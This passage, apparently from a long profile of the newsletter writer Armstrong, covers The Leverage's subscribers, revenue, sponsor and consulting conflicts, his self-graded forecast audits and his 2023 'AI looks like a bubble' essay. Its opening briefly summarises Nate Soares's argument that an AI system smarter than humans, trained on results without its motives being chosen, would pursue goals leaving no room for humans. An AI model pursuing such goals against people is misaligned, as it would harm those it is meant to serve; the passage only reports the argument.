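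Armstrong also devoted an episode to AI safety in September 2025, interviewing Nate Soares, who had just published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares argues that developers grow AI systems without understanding how they work, so a system much smarter than humans would probably pursue goals that leave no room for humans. It wouldn't need to hate anyone to do this, just as people building a road don't hate the ants in its path.

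Armstrong wrote that he deliberately took no side, as he had in his essay on artificial general intelligence. He explained with some care the argument that a developer who trains a system on results selects whatever inner workings produce them, and so doesn't choose the system's motives. He concluded that startups that test their AI products only superficially take on a small risk of something very bad. He was harsher about the safety movement, which he said had failed to slow AI at all, and he asked Soares why the idea had inspired several cults.

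### Readers and revenue

The Leverage had about 30,000 subscribers after six months. Every had sent readers to it, Armstrong had promoted it on X, and readers had recommended it to friends. Then the list began to shrink. At first Armstrong told himself that only casual readers were leaving, which he called "the culling of the herd", but by December 2025 he was panicking. Pérez-González reports that the list began growing again in spring 2026 and had reached roughly 35,000 by June.

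Armstrong blamed the product, saying, "If your users are shrinking, it's because your product isn't good enough." He began working until midnight several nights a week on better charts and extra research. That may have helped, but even a good newsletter often loses some of the readers it gained from a burst of launch publicity once the publicity ends. From October 2025 to June 2026, the list grew by an average of about 2% a month, close to Napkin Math's growth rate in his first year at Every.

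A subscription costs $15 a month or $145 a year. Armstrong chose the price mostly by instinct, since Every charged $20 and $10 felt too low. Supporters can also pay $500 a year as founding members. They largely ignored the extra benefits, so he concluded that they just wanted to back him. He plans to keep raising prices until growth slows or subscribers cancel.

Subscriptions bring in 25–30% of revenue, advertising another 25–30%, and consulting for startups and investment funds the remaining 40–50%. Armstrong has not published total revenue, but these percentages allow a rough estimate for any given number of paying subscribers. SideStack lists "100+", which is only a minimum. The table ignores fees and assumes everyone pays the yearly price.

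| Paying subscribers | Subscription revenue a year | Total revenue a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $14,500 | $48,000–$58,000 |
| 500 | $72,500 | $242,000–$290,000 |
| 1,000 | $145,000 | $483,000–$580,000 |

With 500 paying subscribers, Armstrong would earn a modest income from subscriptions but a good one overall. The newsletter also brings in his consulting clients, so a free reader who runs a fund may be worth more to him than many paying subscribers.

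### Sponsors, clients and investments

Leaving Every freed Armstrong from writing for a company that sold AI products, though he kept his equity in it. He also had to find his own sponsors. Some buy an ordinary advertisement in The Weekend Leverage. Others pay for "What's the Bet", in which Armstrong analyses the sponsor's own business, including its technology, strategy and competitors. He created the format for the software company Notion and sent that issue to everyone for free. The issue still brought in a couple of thousand dollars in new subscriptions, equivalent to about 14 yearly ones.

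Armstrong says no advertiser controls what he writes. He told Pérez-González that he often runs pieces he expects his sponsors to object to, and that this doesn't bother him. He also has a commercial reason to stay independent, because investors have little use for analysis softened for a sponsor. He can be rude about companies that want his attention. When Tools for Humanity, the company behind the Worldcoin cryptocurrency, asked to come on the podcast, Armstrong agreed. He then compared its co-founder Sam Altman, who was offering to solve problems that AI had created, to a drug dealer running a rehab clinic.

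But independence takes more than control over the text. A company that buys a "What's the Bet" issue gets Armstrong to write about it at length, when he might otherwise have chosen a rival or nobody. Companies are unlikely to buy an issue if they expect a bad review, or to buy another after getting one. So the series could lean towards favourable analysis even if Armstrong wrote honestly. In the interview about Amp, Slack insisted on keeping advertisements apart from the AI's recommendations, as Google separates them from its search results. "What's the Bet" can't offer that separation because the sponsor is paying for the analysis itself.

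Armstrong's reply also concerns advertisers, who provide less of his revenue than consulting clients do. If five clients shared the consulting equally, each would provide 8–10% of his revenue, about a third as much as all paying subscribers combined. A startup that pays for his advice may compete with a company he covers, and a fund that pays for it may own part of one. Unlike advertisements, consulting contracts are visible to readers only if he discloses them, and the profile names no clients.

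Armstrong's investments raise a similar question. In his biography on Boston University's page, he calls himself an investor before a writer, and he counts offers to invest alongside others as a sign that an essay has worked. Owning part of a company would give him a reason to want it to succeed, and hoping to invest in one could make him reluctant to offend its founders. There is no evidence that a client or an investment has changed anything he published, but readers would need to know which companies he advises or partly owns to check this.

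## How accurate have Armstrong's forecasts been?

Armstrong tells readers that they should pay him for accuracy, and he has published three audits of his own forecasts. Every published the first two in December 2022 and December 2023. Pérez-González describes the third, "The Leverage Has Yet to Die", which Armstrong published in his own newsletter in 2026.

For the first audit, Armstrong reread everything he had written in the previous 18 months and scored 20 predictions on a scale from 1 ("terrible, awful") to 20 (completely correct). He thought a newsletter writer should average at least 12 over a career and hoped for 15. He said he would quit and "go back to the farm" if he scored below 9. He used the same scale in 2023. In 2026 he had Claude grade his claims from 1 (proved wrong by events) to 5 (proved right).

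| Audit | Claims graded | Grader and scale | Result | Armstrong's rule for quitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 | Armstrong, 1–20 | Mean 16.45, median 17.5 | Average below 9 |
| 2023 | Not stated; over 50 pieces, most with one or two predictions | Armstrong, 1–20 | Mean 18.5, median 19.5 | Average below 9 |
| 2026 | 131, from 86 essays and 13 weekend editions | Claude, 1–5 | 48 fives, 49 fours, three mostly wrong, none false | Accuracy below 85% |

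Armstrong's author page on Every lists no audit for 2024, though the list is incomplete. The closest match is "Some Things I Know (And Some Things I Don't)", from April 2024, whose subtitle is a question about what Armstrong had learned from two years of writing.

### Hits and misses

Armstrong named two bad misses in the 2022 audit, which Every published on 15 December. One was about web3, the attempt to rebuild internet services on the technology behind cryptocurrencies. He had predicted that the bubble would collapse in 2022 and that web3's real uses would then thrive. The bubble collapsed, but he found few uses that mattered.

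The other miss was Twilio, whose software lets companies call and text their customers. Armstrong had written 4,000 words arguing that it would prosper, mainly because it had bought Segment, a customer-data company. The expected benefits never came, and Twilio's shares fell 80% after the essay. Armstrong still liked the idea and called himself "an accurate strategy forecaster if you ignore pricing". He resolved to do more work on valuation in 2023.

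In his most impressive forecast, Armstrong said that SurveyMonkey would have to rebrand and would still lose to its rival Qualtrics. Two weeks later the company changed its name to Momentive.AI, and its executives contacted him to ask whether someone had leaked the plan. He also argued in an essay that Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, needed allies against Microsoft. Two weeks later, Notion announced a partnership with Slack.

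Some of the other wins are less clear. Armstrong argued in September 2021 that social networks would have to let their biggest stars break the rules, and within two weeks *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Facebook was doing so. That was a good inference about something Facebook had kept quiet, but it was already happening. He also counted as wins his predictions that Snapchat and Twitter would suffer from Apple's limits on tracking users and from the rise of short videos. Snap's shares fell 80% in a year when the Nasdaq index fell by about a third, so the general slump in technology shares doesn't account for the whole drop. Twitter is weaker evidence, because its mass layoffs followed Elon Musk's takeover.

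Armstrong took credit for arguing that the pursuit of returns was corrupting crypto, a view that the collapse of the fraudulent exchange FTX seemed to confirm. He also acknowledged that he had been wrong to expect web3 to prove useful. When he left Every in 2025, he reminded readers that he had warned them "how crypto would fail to fix the problems of the internet", but he did not mention his mistake about web3.

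In the second audit, which Every published on 21 December 2023, Armstrong faulted himself for expecting people to get serious about how algorithms choose what they see online. He also lost points for some grand theories about the internet that nothing had yet confirmed, although nothing had refuted them either. His correct predictions included a crash among businesses serving online creators and further layoffs at media companies.

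He also counted as correct his claim that the acquisition of Pornhub was a scam. In support, he wrote that he had spoken to Bloomberg, that the investor Bill Ackman had shared the piece, and that it had drawn millions of views, none of which is evidence that the deal was a scam.

A year earlier, Armstrong had warned against this kind of reasoning. He had found no relationship between how widely a post spread and how accurate it was. Some of his best analyses "barely got read", while some of his worst spread widely. He thought readers shared whatever sounded smart. The finding is plausible, but 20 predictions are too few to establish it. In a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 before statisticians would usually rule out chance. Most of his scores were also high, which leaves little variation in accuracy to compare with popularity.

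### Why an average is not a success rate

Armstrong described his 2022 average as "roughly 80% accuracy". His average of 16.45 out of 20 is about 82%, but that is an average grade and doesn't show that four in five predictions came true. Twenty scores with the same mean and median could all be 14 or higher, or could include five scores of 10 or lower.

The average score he needed to keep writing was also easy to reach. If he got 10 predictions completely right and 10 completely wrong, he would average 10.5, above the cutoff of 9. To fall below it, he would have to get 12 of the 20 wrong.

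A bigger problem is that Armstrong decided what counted as a prediction after he knew how things had turned out. An essay contains many statements about the future, some too vague to grade, and it is easier to remember the ones that came true. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the AI industry, also grades its own forecasts, but it lists them separately beforehand. Each forecast names an event that should happen within about a year, and the next edition grades it and gives a reason. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, the report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits.

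Armstrong's higher numbers don't show that he is the better forecaster. The State of AI Report deliberately predicts unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, and counts a forecast as wrong if the event comes late. The forecasts in Armstrong's essays rarely had deadlines.

Armstrong also didn't say how likely he thought each outcome was. By contrast, Scott Alexander's *2020 Predictions* on Astral Codex Ten gave a 90% chance that Boris Johnson would still be Britain's prime minister at the end of the year and a 20% chance that Bitcoin would be above $10,000. Readers can then check whether about nine in ten of the 90% forecasts and one in five of the 20% forecasts came true. Without such numbers, predicting that media layoffs would continue can earn the same 20 points as predicting that SurveyMonkey would rebrand, even though almost anyone could have predicted the layoffs.

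### Would The Leverage pass its own test?

Under his current rule, Armstrong will shut down The Leverage if its accuracy ever falls below 85%. Pérez-González reports the rule but not how he defines accuracy, and whether he meets the threshold depends on the definition. The grades she lists cover 100 of the 131 claims. The other 31 were presumably graded 3, neither right nor wrong, though some may have been too recent to judge. The table counts all 31 as 3s and the three "mostly wrong" claims as 2s.

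| Possible definition of accuracy | Result | At least 85%? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims graded five | 48 of 131, or 37% | No |
| Share graded four or five | 97 of 131, or 74% | No |
| Average grade as a share of the maximum | 4.08 out of 5, or 82% | No |
| Fours and fives, with half credit for threes | 112.5 of 131, or 86% | Yes |
| Fours and fives, leaving out the threes | 97 of 100, or 97% | Yes |

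His "roughly 80%" in 2022 uses the third definition. By that method, both The Leverage and the 2022 version of Napkin Math would have to close. Leaving out the threes is reasonable if nobody can judge those forecasts yet, but much less reasonable if they came half true, because a writer could then raise the score by being vague.

Using Claude removes some of Armstrong's temptation to grade himself generously, but he still wrote the claims and chose the grader. AI graders can be severe. The developer dschnurr (2025) built a system that extracts every prediction from *All-In*, a podcast about technology and politics, and grades each with citations from a web search. Most of the hosts did little better than a coin flip. However, dschnurr was grading other people's predictions and had no newsletter that might close if the scores were poor.

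A self-reported score can differ enormously from an outsider's. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), the programmer Dan Luu recalls checking the 86% accuracy that admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil cite. Luu scored the same predictions at 7%. Such a large gap is unlikely for Armstrong because his named hits are much more solid, but the example shows how much a score depends on who grades the vague predictions.

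Armstrong has little commercial reason to be strict. He told Pérez-González that the audits don't bring in revenue because readers don't think about accuracy. He does them as a discipline, and few business columnists do anything similar.

### Was AI a bubble in 2023?

Armstrong acted on his resolution about valuation within seven weeks. In *AI Looks Like a Bubble*, published by Every on 2 February 2023, he argued that investors were paying too much for anything with AI in its description. Shares in the media company BuzzFeed had risen about 260% in two days on reports that it would use OpenAI's technology for quizzes. Shares in C3.ai, which sells AI software to businesses, had just risen 21% when it announced a generative AI product, though at about $23 they were still far below their peak of $161. Some startups with no revenue were raising money at billion-dollar valuations. Armstrong had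 also heard, but could not confirm, that OpenAI was worth $29 billion on revenue of less than $50 million.

Armstrong doubted the prices investors were paying for AI, though he called it probably the most exciting technology since the personal computer. He wrote that innovation "DOES NOT EQUAL INVESTMENT OPPORTUNITIES". Doctorow (2023), in *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, made a related distinction between bubbles that leave something useful behind, as the dotcom bubble did, and bubbles that leave nothing. AI's progress since 2023 doesn't prove Armstrong wrong, because a technology can change the world even if many of its early investors lose everything, as happened with railways and the internet.

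That December he counted the essay as a strong win. He wrote that prices were "out of control", that venture capitalists regretted paying 100 times a startup's annual recurring revenue, and that he was hearing "backroom whispers" that growth had stalled at most AI startups. But he had started from high prices in February. To show that they were too high, he needed them to fall, or the companies to grow too little to justify them, and rumors are weak evidence of either. Many people shared his suspicion. DeepLearning.AI's *Hype Overshoots Reality* quotes an investor who called AI companies "extremely overvalued" that March. It also reports that generative AI startups raised $14.1 billion in the first half of 2023, against $2.5 billion in all of 2022.

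OpenAI did grow into its $29 billion valuation. If the rumour was right, investors in early 2023 were paying at least 580 times its revenue. At the $300 billion valuation of April 2025, they were paying about 24 times that year's projected revenue, because revenue had grown more than 250-fold while the valuation had risen tenfold. In November 2026 the company was valued at $1.25 trillion, 43 times its valuation when Armstrong wrote. Ignoring dilution, it would have to lose almost 98% of that value before someone who bought at $29 billion lost money.

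Other companies fit his argument better. BuzzFeed's shares lost their entire gain within months. Many startups from that period may also have been bad investments, but that wouldn't mean AI investors lost money overall. If someone had put equal amounts into OpenAI and 39 other startups, and all 39 had failed, the OpenAI stake would still have returned slightly more than the total invested, before dilution.

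Talk of a bubble has grown since, and much more of the money is now borrowed. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year (*Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). Some of the borrowers are very profitable. Luu puts the operating profit of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at $80 billion for the first half of 2026, up 30%, though most of its business is still advertising. Such profits make debt easier to repay, but they don't show that the new data centres will earn back what they cost.

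If prices crash in 2027, Armstrong can say he warned readers four years earlier. He should get only partial credit, because most of the investment that would be lost hadn't yet been made in 2023. The State of AI Report counts early calls as misses, on the principle that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". Its own investment forecasts have been among its least accurate, scoring 38% even with half credit.

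Armstrong could have avoided the problem by saying in February 2023 what would prove him wrong. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), which grades Aschenbrenner's predictions, lists the evidence that would change each verdict. Armstrong might have predicted, for example, that most AI startups that raised money in early 2023 would be worth less two years later, and he may well have been right. "AI looks like a bubble" was a sensible warning about some companies but bad advice about the most important one. A fair grade in December 2023 would have been "too early to say".

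### Armstrong's own money

Armstrong admitted in the 2022 audit that he had no "skin in the game", and compared himself to a man on a couch shouting at football players. He had never invested on the basis of his analysis and kept almost all his money in index funds, though he had put $5,000 into the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which he mentioned ruefully under the web3 miss. Friends with newsletters of a similar size ran funds of $10 million to $20 million. He considered raising one but decided it would distract him from writing and tempt him to promote his own holdings.

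He now presents himself as an investor. In his biography on Boston University's page, he writes that he has been "operating and investing in Silicon Valley for years", and Reletter lists him as "Writer and Investor". He may have begun investing after 2022, or he may be counting his work finding deals for venture funds, which put other people's money at risk. His equity in Every also gave him at least some stake in whether AI companies did well.

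Neither biography lists his investments or their returns. The returns would be a useful check on the audits because they depend on the price he paid, which his scores mostly leave out. For example, he could have lost 80% of an investment in Twilio even if it was a good company.
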